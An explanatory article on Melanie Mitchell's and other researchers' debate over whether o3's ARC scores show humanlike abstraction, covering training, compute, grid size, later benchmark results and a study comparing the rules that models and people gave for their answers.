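# Melanie Mitchell and cognitive scientists on whether o3's ARC results show humanlike abstraction

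## The ARC puzzles, o3's score and Mitchell's question

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which a solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another, then makes the same change to a new grid. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence, and for five years AI systems did badly on it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called o3 had scored up to 87.5%. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines, wrote the next day that the result was amazing. She also wrote that nobody yet knew whether o3 had used the kind of reasoning Chollet built the puzzles to measure.

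Leading models have since scored close to the maximum on the original puzzles. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) still ask whether such scores reflect the competence the test is supposed to measure.

### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle starts with a few demonstrations, usually three. Each is a pair of grids, one before and one after a hidden transformation. The solver must then produce the matching output grid for a new input grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours.

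In 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest on the puzzles, and the organisation of the same name now maintains them. Its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a small example in which every grid is two cells by two. In one demonstration, the top left cell is blue and the rest are black, and in the output all four cells are blue. Another starts with a yellow cell at the bottom left and ends with four yellow cells. The last does the same with magenta. The new input has a light blue cell at the bottom right. The rule is that the coloured cell's colour fills the whole grid, so the answer is four light blue cells.

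The solver must build an output grid of the right size rather than choose from a list of options. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but ARC allows two attempts.

People normally see the grids as colours. The AI systems that do well on ARC receive them as text, in rows of digits with one digit for each colour. Mitchell gives the usual code in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture of December 2025: 0 is black, 1 blue, 4 yellow, 6 magenta, 8 light blue, and so on up to 9. In that code the puzzle looks like this, with a slash between the top row and the bottom row:

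| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| New input and correct answer | 0 0 / 0 8 | 8 8 / 8 8 |

The match between digits and colours is arbitrary, so yellow could be 7 without changing the puzzle. But digits have properties that colours lack, such as size, which allow a solver to use rules that someone looking at the coloured version couldn't. A solver could get this puzzle right by finding the largest number in the input and writing it in every cell, with no idea of a colour spreading.

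### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet kept the material this bare to compare people and machines fairly. A test full of words or school facts would favor language models, which are trained on more text than anyone could read. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) presents ARC as a measure of fluid intelligence, psychologists' term for the ability to handle new problems that stored knowledge does not cover. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from little experience. In ARC, the experience is the demonstrations and the skill is the rule behind them.

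Solvers still need some prior knowledge, and Chollet based his choice of what to assume on the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge. The theory holds that human thought rests on a few basic systems of concepts. The ones that matter most for ARC concern objects (which persist and act on each other when they touch), small numbers and comparisons such as more and fewer, and simple geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. Spelke and Chollet regard this knowledge as innate. Mitchell notes that this claim is controversial, though ARC hardly depends on it, since people have these concepts long before they try the puzzles.

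Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand, published 800 and held back 200 so that nobody could train a system on them. He warned in 2019 that shortcuts to a high score might exist and that he had not shown that scores track the general ability the test is meant to measure.

### Why Mitchell cared about the puzzles

Mitchell had worked on analogy since the 1980s. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* while teaching high school mathematics, talked Hofstadter into giving her an internship, and then spent six years working with him on Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, then pqrs would naturally change to pqrt. With ppqqrrss, the solver has to treat pairs of letters the way it treated single letters before, a kind of shift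 that Hofstadter called conceptual slippage.

People do this all the time outside the laboratory. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the word "bridge". Someone who knows bridges over rivers can also make sense of the bridge of a song, a bridge loan or bridging the gender gap. The vision systems of that time could label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge but had none of the wider concept.

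The same review describes a case that helps explain her caution about scores. RAVEN was a collection of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing picture from eight candidates. RAVEN's makers had produced each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right answer, so a solver could find the right answer by choosing the candidate with the most common shape, shading and size. Another group trained a neural network on only the eight candidates, without the puzzle itself. It got about 90% right, matching the best reported results for systems given both the puzzle and the candidates.

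ARC offers no candidate answers to compare, and it gives a solver only a few examples from which to pick up accidental regularities. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she thought of ARC as "an analogy challenge". In a 2023 newsletter post, *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, she wrote that a system that could solve ARC problems in general would be a significant step towards humanlike abstraction. Less than two years later, she had to decide whether o3's success was the kind she had meant.

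### o3-preview's score and Chollet's reading of it

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. The version of o3 tested in December 2024, o3-preview, scored 75.7% on a set of 100 puzzles, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computation. The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 is a different one. The puzzle set is called "semi-private" because ARC Prize does not publish it but has to send the puzzles over the internet to a company's model to test it.

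The model made six independent attempts, or samples, at each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher, and its most frequent answer counted. OpenAI had also trained the model on part of the public ARC puzzles, and the higher score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. With only 100 puzzles, the standard error at 87.5% is about three percentage points, which makes the exact score somewhat uncertain but is far too small to explain the jump from 5%.

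Chollet, who had long said that language models could not do this, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, older models store a vast number of small procedures learned from text and answer by fetching one that fits, which fails when they have no stored procedure for a puzzle. He thought o3 could combine old pieces into a new procedure while working on a puzzle, by searching through many possible chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning the model writes out before answering), guided by some kind of evaluator. He presented this as speculation because OpenAI had published little about the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the talk of search was misguided and suggested that o3 might be a single language model writing out its reasoning in the ordinary way.

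Chollet also did not think that o3 had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental ability. He reported that o3 still failed some "very easy tasks", which he took as a sign that it differed fundamentally from human intelligence. Based on early trials, he expected that o3 might score under 30% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would score over 95%. High scores on the original test also no longer required a model like o3. Chollet noted that a large ensemble of contest programs that needed little computing power could by then reach 81% on ARC's private puzzles.

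### Mitchell's three assumptions

In her post of 21 December 2024, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell returns to why she had valued ARC. She had assumed that a solver would need little or no training on ARC-like puzzles because core knowledge would be enough. That year's ARC Prize winners had raised the best score on the private puzzles to about 55%, partly by generating many extra puzzles and fine-tuning a language model on them (training an existing model further on one kind of problem).

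She had also assumed that a few demonstrations would be enough for each puzzle. But for each test puzzle, winning teams created variations on the demonstrations and trained the model on those as well before it answered.

Her last assumption was that a solver should need only modest computation. But the winners had their models generate a great many candidate answers, or short programs that would draw an answer, and picked the best by voting or similar means. Some teams used one of these methods and some used all of them. Mitchell was surprised at how well they worked, and "a bit disappointed".

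Earlier in 2024, in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell wrote that the better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do. This was after Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got about half of a sample of public ARC puzzles right by having GPT-4o write some 5,000 programs for each one. A chess computer, for example, looks through enormous numbers of positions, while a good human player looks at few because the player recognises what kind of position it is. On this view, the amount of computation matters because a solver that needs a thousand attempts may be using search where a person would use the concept.

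This seems to apply only in part to o3-preview. It used a great deal of computation and had trained on ARC puzzles, but it did not seem to rely on manufactured puzzles or demonstrations, though Mitchell said she could not be certain. She had complained on social media of "brute-force compute", but now granted that a trained model produces each chain of thought with some intelligence, so "heuristic search" was the better term. That is close to Chollet's account, but they disagreed about how much the score shows. Chollet took success on puzzles the model had never seen as evidence that it could adapt to novelty, while Mitchell wanted to know whether what it had worked out for a puzzle would be useful outside that puzzle.

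### Abstraction and generalization

Mitchell argues that a major purpose of abstraction is to generalize, which means using a concept one already has to recognize a new situation and act on it. A system that solves a puzzle about shapes staying the same has the concept only if it can apply the same idea about as easily in other situations.

Her example of a system that fails this test is a neural network trained to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against bricks. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained networks that became very good at the game. When other researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels, a trained network did much worse. Mitchell concluded that such a network had no concept of a paddle or a ball and had learned which patterns of pixels go with which moves.

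*Schema Networks* (2017) reports the experiment. With the paddle raised, a player trained by a standard method from screen images alone averaged 0.6 points a game, while the paper's proposed system, which represents objects and causes explicitly, averaged 41. That comparison omits the standard player's score on the unaltered game, so it does not show how much the player's score dropped. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), a similar player scored over 400 points on the original game and at most 3 on versions with changes chosen not to matter to a human.

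These networks had learned only one game, whereas o3 had trained on a large share of the world's text, so their failure is poor evidence about o3's concepts. But it does prove that a system can get an excellent score without having any concepts.

Psychologists describe this gap as one between performance, what someone achieves on a test, and competence, the general ability the test is meant to reveal. In Mitchell's example, a baby of a few months will not look for a toy hidden under a cloth. Jean Piaget inferred that babies of that age do not know that hidden things still exist. Many later researchers think that they do know, but forget the toy or cannot yet manage the movements needed to reach it. On that view, the babies' competence exceeds their performance. The solver that fills a grid with the largest digit is the opposite case, because it answers perfectly without grasping the idea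 behind the puzzle.

### The tests she proposed

In her December post, Mitchell describes kinds of evidence that could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could give o3 variants of a puzzle it had solved. For the colour-filling puzzle, that might mean a larger grid or a coloured cell in another position. They could also vary the concept more freely, for example by having a colour fill the inside of an outline. Her group had built a set of puzzles called ConceptARC for this purpose. Researchers could also test the concept outside ARC, for instance in strings of letters, and in situations of greater or lesser complexity.

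Failing on close variants would be strong evidence that a model lacks a general concept, but succeeding on them would be weaker evidence that it has one, because a model trained on ARC might be good at coloured grids and little else. Testing the model in another domain is more demanding, and Mitchell asked for such tests in her 2021 review, long before any model did well on ARC.

She also wanted researchers to study how the systems work internally and whether they can explain their answers in terms of the concepts that the puzzles are about. OpenAI had disclosed too little for outsiders to examine o3's workings, but anyone with access to a model can ask it for the rule behind its answer. The usefulness of the reply depends on whether the model used that rule to produce the grid.

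## Task-specific training, computing cost and grid size in o3's score

Outsiders could not inspect o3-preview, so at first they had only its score and a few facts about how OpenAI got it. ARC Prize's rules allowed the company to train the model on public ARC puzzles beforehand. The 75.7% run stayed within the $10,000 spending limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, but the higher-scoring run, which made 1,024 attempts per puzzle, went far over it. The scores might therefore reflect the training or the repeated attempts rather than a general ability to abstract.

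### Training on ARC puzzles

Chollet divided his 1,000 puzzles into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and two hidden sets of 100. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the training puzzles, or 300, and gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

Mitchell had assumed that core knowledge would be enough to solve ARC, and in a footnote to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she wondered whether o3 could do as well without the extra training. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was harsher in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, a post from the same week. He argued that people need far fewer than hundreds of practice puzzles, and that OpenAI's announcement video could make viewers think the model had taken the test with no preparation. Marcus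 accepted that the test had followed ARC's rules, but he objected to the impression OpenAI gave and to the lack of a score for the same model without ARC training. He said Chollet had agreed that this score would have been the best thing to show.

One reply is that the training puzzles are meant to be trained on, since they introduce a solver to the format and to the core knowledge that the other puzzles draw on. OpenAI staff also said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further tuning on ARC at the end. Mitchell had described the training as fine-tuning, but a last round of training on ARC alone would specialise a model far more than 300 puzzles mixed in with everything else. Even a tiny fraction could still have a large effect if OpenAI trained the model on those puzzles many times, and the company did not say how it had used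 them.

The hidden puzzles are a better defence. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the answers to 300 of them does not give the answer to another. The scores are also evidence against memorisation. With six attempts per puzzle, o3-preview got 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 75.7% on the 100 semi-private ones. The public answers had been online for years, so a model relying on memory should have scored far higher on those puzzles. The gap is only seven points, which could be due to chance with so few semi-private puzzles.

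Practice could still have helped more generally, by teaching a model that the digits stand for colours, that the grids contain objects, and what sorts of transformation Chollet tended to use. A person sees the colours and objects just by looking at the picture.

The training also complicates comparisons with older models. The forum post *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated* argues that other AI systems had not trained on the puzzles, so their scores should not be shown beside o3's without a caveat. A commenter replied that progress in machine learning usually consists of new data and a slightly different method. Marcus similarly complained that the published graphs made the jump look bigger by leaving out rival results. The scores of OpenAI's own models had been rising for months. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by Mike Knoop in which o1-preview scored 21%,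 o1 32% and o1 Pro about 50%, all in 2024.

### The released model

Public o3 offers a partial check. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that this includes the training puzzles. ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the public puzzles are widely available online.

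Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, interpreted the lower scores as a failure to reproduce the December result. He added that an MIT group had reached 61% in November 2024, though he was not certain the two tests were comparable.

But ARC Prize had tested a different model, so this was not really a replication. Public o3 is smaller than o3-preview and accepts images as well as text. It also had less computation available, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. The model also lost points at medium effort because it returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. At high effort it answered only 37 and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model finished first tended to be the easier ones.

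To measure the effect of the training, someone would have to test two copies of the same model, one trained on the 300 puzzles and one not, with the same number of attempts. Without that comparison, no one can attribute the drop from 75.7% to 53% to training. Public o3 scored ten times as high as GPT-4o without direct training on ARC, so most of o3-preview's improvement over GPT-4o did not depend on the 300 puzzles.

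### Samples, votes and cost

The two settings differed in how many samples went into the vote:

| o3-preview on the 100 semi-private puzzles | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens (pieces of text) per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, as revised in December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

Voting helps when the right answer comes up more often than any one wrong answer. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 30% of its attempts, and its mistakes are all different. With six attempts, there is about a 42% chance that the right grid appears at most once, in which case it cannot win outright. With 1,024 attempts, it will appear about 300 times and win easily. But if the model makes the same mistake in 60% of its attempts, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. So a score of 87.5% means that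 the right grid was usually the model's most common answer, though the model could have got many of those puzzles wrong in most of its attempts.

Each attempt works out to about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the higher-compute setting used about 172 times as much computation by making more attempts. The extra computation raised the score by 11.8 points. At the revised prices, each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000.

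The dollar figures have changed because ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. It first reported a cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles with six samples, or about $17 per puzzle, and gave no figure for the higher setting. In March 2025 it switched to o1-pro's price, which raised the $17 to $167. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the costs in the table. ARC Prize had also paid people roughly $5 per puzzle to solve ARC puzzles, so even the cheaper setting cost about five times as much as a person.

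Price is weak evidence of whether a model has a concept, since a company can cut its prices without changing how the model reasons. The amount of reasoning seems more relevant, given Mitchell's view that better abstraction means less search, but it is also unreliable because a model may write far more than a puzzle needs. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe an ARC puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

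### Whether o3 searched

When Mitchell replaced "brute force" with "heuristic search", she compared o3 with two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by a formula that people had written. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a trained neural network to decide which moves were worth exploring. She thought o3 was doing something more like AlphaGo, with a language model's training guiding each attempt. According to Chollet, brute-force enumeration of possible solutions had scored up to 50% on ARC years earlier.

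Chollet thought o3 was doing a fuller kind of search, a tree search, which builds a chain of thought step by step, scores the unfinished versions, drops the poor ones and goes back to try other branches. He thought this explained why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

Lambert answered that repeated attempts and a vote would account for the tens of millions of tokens, with no tree and no separate evaluator. That total would be impossibly long for one chain of thought, but o3 had written 1,024 chains of about 55,000 tokens each, a length one model can write from start to finish. Lambert also noted that OpenAI employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewarded for good answers.

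This removes Chollet's main reason for supposing a tree search, though it does not rule one out. Within each attempt, o3 could still have searched more loosely. In 55,000 tokens, a model can suggest a rule, find that it does not fit one of the demonstrations, and try another. Chollet and colleagues quote later models doing this, including Claude Opus 4.5, which noticed that its solution broke a requirement and looked again. People also try out rules and reject them, so Mitchell's question depends less on whether o3 searched than on whether the rules it considered involved objects and shapes or only patterns of digits.

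### Large grids

O3-preview's advantage may also have come partly from handling long inputs better. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, sorted the 400 public puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and struggled above about 512 cells. With o3-preview, the limit rose to perhaps 4,096. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,024 cells, so a model that improved only at handling large grids could solve many more of them.

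Bober-Irizar checked whether larger puzzles have harder rules, using results from a study in which about ten people had tried each puzzle. Size made no clear difference to how often people succeeded. o3-preview did better than the average person in that study on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

Large grids are harder for a model to handle as text than as pictures. When a grid is written as rows of digits, two vertically adjacent cells may be dozens of tokens apart, so the model has to piece together a tall object from scattered digits. It may also have to write up to 1,800 tokens without losing its place. In several cases o3-preview's answer clearly reflected the right idea but left out a row or was the wrong size. In earlier work, Bober-Irizar and colleagues let models attempt the puzzles in column order as well as row order, which raised some scores by up to a factor of two.

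Bober-Irizar also doubled every row and column of puzzles that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved. This quadruples the number of cells but hardly changes the idea. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved at the first try, it solved only 8 in enlarged form. Some of that drop is probably noise, since the 39 came from 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had earlier recorded as solved, and o1-mini failed the other 18 with no change to the grids. But a fall from 39 to 8 is too large for noise alone to explain.

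He had no access to o3, so the experiment shows only that grid size can hold a model back, not how much of o3-preview's gain came from overcoming that limit. It also doesn't distinguish a model that loses track of the rule on a large grid from one that knows the rule but slips while writing the answer. Still, older models may have understood more than their scores suggested, like the babies who know where the toy is but cannot reach for it. If so, the jump to o3-preview may exaggerate the improvement in reasoning.

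### Familiarity with ARC in later models

By January 2026, ARC Prize had concluded that hidden puzzles no longer protected the benchmark as well as they once had. A hidden test set exposes ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. Chollet and colleagues describe a newer problem. Reasoning models can adapt what they learned in training to somewhat different problems, so a model trained on a lot of ARC material can do well on hidden puzzles that resemble the public ones without being equally good at unfamiliar problems in general.

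Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt gives the model only grids of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Because this colour code is arbitrary, the model could hardly have worked it out from the puzzle and had almost certainly learned it from ARC material.

A model can be familiar with ARC's colours without knowing the answers to its tasks. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this familiarity helps or tell whether the AI companies caused it deliberately. Still, they are more guarded in the report than Chollet was in December 2024, when he called o3 capable of adapting to tasks it had never encountered. They credit reasoning models with some fluid intelligence but say that the models' performance depends on how well their training covers a field,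 and that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way.

### Scores in late 2026

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC but harder puzzles. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle in testing, while the public version of o3 scored below 3%. ARC-AGI-3 differs more from ARC. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

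That gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a record score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and by November several models were close to the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public o3, medium effort (April 2025) | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
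| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Costs also fell. On ARC-AGI-2, the public version of o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort, at $2.52 a puzzle. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle, and 54% at $31 a puzzle when an outside program made it check and revise its answers.

Smaller systems that run without internet access have also caught up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four contest teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. ARC Prize never sends those puzzles to an AI company, so a leak is less likely to explain these scores than scores on the semi-private set.

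ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on how a model keeps track of a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, at a total cost of about $26,000. With OpenAI's own system for preserving its earlier reasoning, the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000. People in ARC Prize's tests received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

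The number of moves is more informative than the cost, because it measures how much experience a player needs before it can act on a rule. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after models learned to finish the games, but GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's system, used fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels. These results make it hard to argue that current models succeed only because they have seen many ARC grids, but the results come from much later models than o3. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

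ARC Prize also read the notes the model kept while playing. GPT-6 Astra had invented a compact shorthand for the objects in a game, how they affected each other and what it planned to do next. In one game it wrote down the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west.

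## The rules that models and people gave for their answers

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of what it was tracking during a game. The closest equivalent for o3 is a set of rules that Mitchell's group collected by asking the model to explain its answers to grid puzzles. The group tested public o3, not the o3-preview model that had set the record. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared o3's rules with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with rules that people had written. The study first appeared in October 2025 under another title, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has accepted it for 2026.

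### How the study worked

The puzzles came from ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023. They are simpler than Chollet's, and each focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, or counting, which makes it easier to tell whether a solver has missed the concept. Each concept has ten handmade puzzles with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 test items.

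For each puzzle, a model had one attempt to give a rule in ordinary language and an output grid. The prompt was similar to the one ARC Prize had used for o3. The models received the puzzles as rows of digits in some runs and as images in others. Beger and colleagues also varied whether the models could run Python code and, for o3, how long it reasoned. The human answers came from the original ConceptARC experiment, in which people saw coloured grids.

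Members of the team then sorted the rules by hand, using the puzzle designers' rules as a guide. An intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designer had in mind. An unintended rule also fits the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. One member classified each rule, another reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful ones.

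Four people independently sorted the same 192 rules to test how reliable the sorting was. On average, any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. That is high enough to trust large differences between models and people, but a gap of a few points could be due to how the raters judged the rules. The raters could probably tell that some rules came from people, who sometimes mentioned the buttons in the experiment's interface.

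### Right grids with odd rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest shapes in the grid. One person's rule was to "remove the topmost and bottom-most shapes" and leave the middle ones unchanged. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, an early poster on the o3 results by Beger, Fu and colleagues, gives o3's rule for the same puzzle: "Delete every color region that touches any edge of the grid." That works only when the highest and lowest shapes touch an edge and the others don't. The rule is incorrect because it gives the wrong result for two of the demonstrations, but o3's output grid was right.

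In another puzzle from the poster, the answer is a single row of colours, ordered from the outermost to the innermost. o3 listed the colours from most to least common instead. That order fits all the demonstrations, so it counts as an unintended rule, but it would fail on a thin frame around a large block.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, Mitchell describes a puzzle about horizontal and vertical lines for which Claude gave a humanlike rule about orientation. o3's rule did not fit the demonstrations but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule, which used numerical properties of the digits, fit the demonstrations, but it produced the wrong grid.

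### Results with digits

At medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right without Python and 75.6% with it. People got 73% right on their first attempt, so on accuracy alone o3 was about level with them. The table shows what kinds of rules came with the right grids, using the runs with Python for the models:

| | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
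|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is a little too low, because almost a fifth of people's rules were unclear or did not answer the question. Excluding those rules raises it to about 9%, a third of o3's rate.

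Many of the models' unintended rules depended on the digits that stood for colours. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 proposed overwriting one colour with "the largest non-zero colour", which worked because the colour that mattered happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations. Other rules replaced a spatial idea with a statistic. Claude identified the bottom shape in an overlapping stack as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule would have given the right answer on all three of the puzzle's test inputs, so more tests of the same sort would not have exposed it.

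Some rules read like computer programs. For a task that required extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 described a five-step procedure for finding the shortest repeating sequence in the rows and then in the columns. Beger and colleagues suggest that models turn to such procedures after simpler patterns fail.

Unintended rules were most common for puzzles with overlapping shapes, where they made up 71% of the models' rules that fit the demonstrations. They made up 52% for "clean up" puzzles, in which the solver removes stray cells from a picture. Those puzzles also had the largest gap in accuracy between o3 and people, with o3 at 47% and people at 89%. Part of that gap may come from the size of the answer, because the solver has to reproduce the rest of the grid exactly. In counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 did better than people, with 80% accuracy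 compared with 61%.

### What the shortcuts cost

The published percentages allow two further calculations, which are not results that Beger and colleagues report. One is how often o3's grid was right, given the kind of rule it stated:

| o3's rule, with digits and Python | Items | Right grids | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 | 96% |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 | 35% |

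Unintended rules were often worse as well as unusual. They fit the demonstrations, but when o3 gave one, it got the next grid wrong almost half the time. Harder puzzles could explain some of the difference, since they might lead a model both to look for odd rules and to make more mistakes.

The other calculation is the share of all 480 items on which a solver had both the right grid and the intended rule. For o3 it is 55%. For people it is 54% if none of their unclassified rules were intended ones, and about 67% if intended rules were as common among the unclassified rules as among the classified ones. The higher figure seems more plausible, since someone can have the right idea and describe it badly. Even so, o3 was at most moderately behind the average participant on this stricter measure, a much smaller difference than the comparison of 27% with 7% suggests.

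By the same calculation, Claude stated the intended rule on 276 items, one more than o3, although o3 produced about 100 more correct grids. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore mislead readers about which one found the intended concepts more often.

o3 was also inconsistent. Across its runs with digits, it stated the intended rule at least once for 412 items, or 86%. It seems that o3 could often find the designer's concept but did not reliably choose it. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 items three times, o3's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% of the items. A single odd rule is therefore weak evidence about how o3 usually solves that puzzle, though the overall rates are more stable.

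### Objects and cells

Beger and colleagues also compared the words in the rules that came with correct grids. They made one list of words about objects, such as "shape", "square" and "line", and another of words about the grid, such as "cell", "row" and "value". People's rules were much more likely than the models' to contain an object word and much less likely to contain a grid word. In 13 of the 16 concept groups, people also used more words for the concept being tested, though some of those differences were small.

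The models used fewer object words in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, but people did not. People who missed the intended rule were apparently still thinking about objects, as the theory of core knowledge would predict.

This evidence is weaker than the classification of rules. The team chose the words after reading the rules and calls the analysis preliminary. And because the models had received rows of numbers, they would naturally write about rows and values even if they had worked out which digits formed an object.

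### Results with images

When o3 was given images, its accuracy at medium effort fell to 29.2% with Python and 5.6% without it. Python probably helped by letting o3 use image-processing software to read the grid. Claude and Gemini stayed below 7% with or without Python.

With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the items, more often than it produced the right grid. So did Claude, with 14.4% for rules and 6.9% for grids, and Gemini, with 23.5% and 5.8%. Accuracy therefore understated how often the models stated the intended rule, whereas with digits it had overstated it.

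When o3 worked from images instead of digits, its grid accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of its rules that were the intended ones fell by only about 17 points, from 57% to 40%. When it stated the intended rule, it produced the right grid only about half the time with images, compared with 96% with digits.

Visual errors explain much of the models' low scores on the images. The models misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, similarly traced about 80% of the failures of image-reading models on ARC-style puzzles to perception. A low score on the images is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concepts.

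### Whether the models used the rules they stated

All of this assumes that a model's stated rule is related to how it found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, even when both were wrong. The rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers in digit format, and in over 90% of answers for every model and format. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the rules are faithful, but calls them "only a first approximation" to an explanation of the answer.

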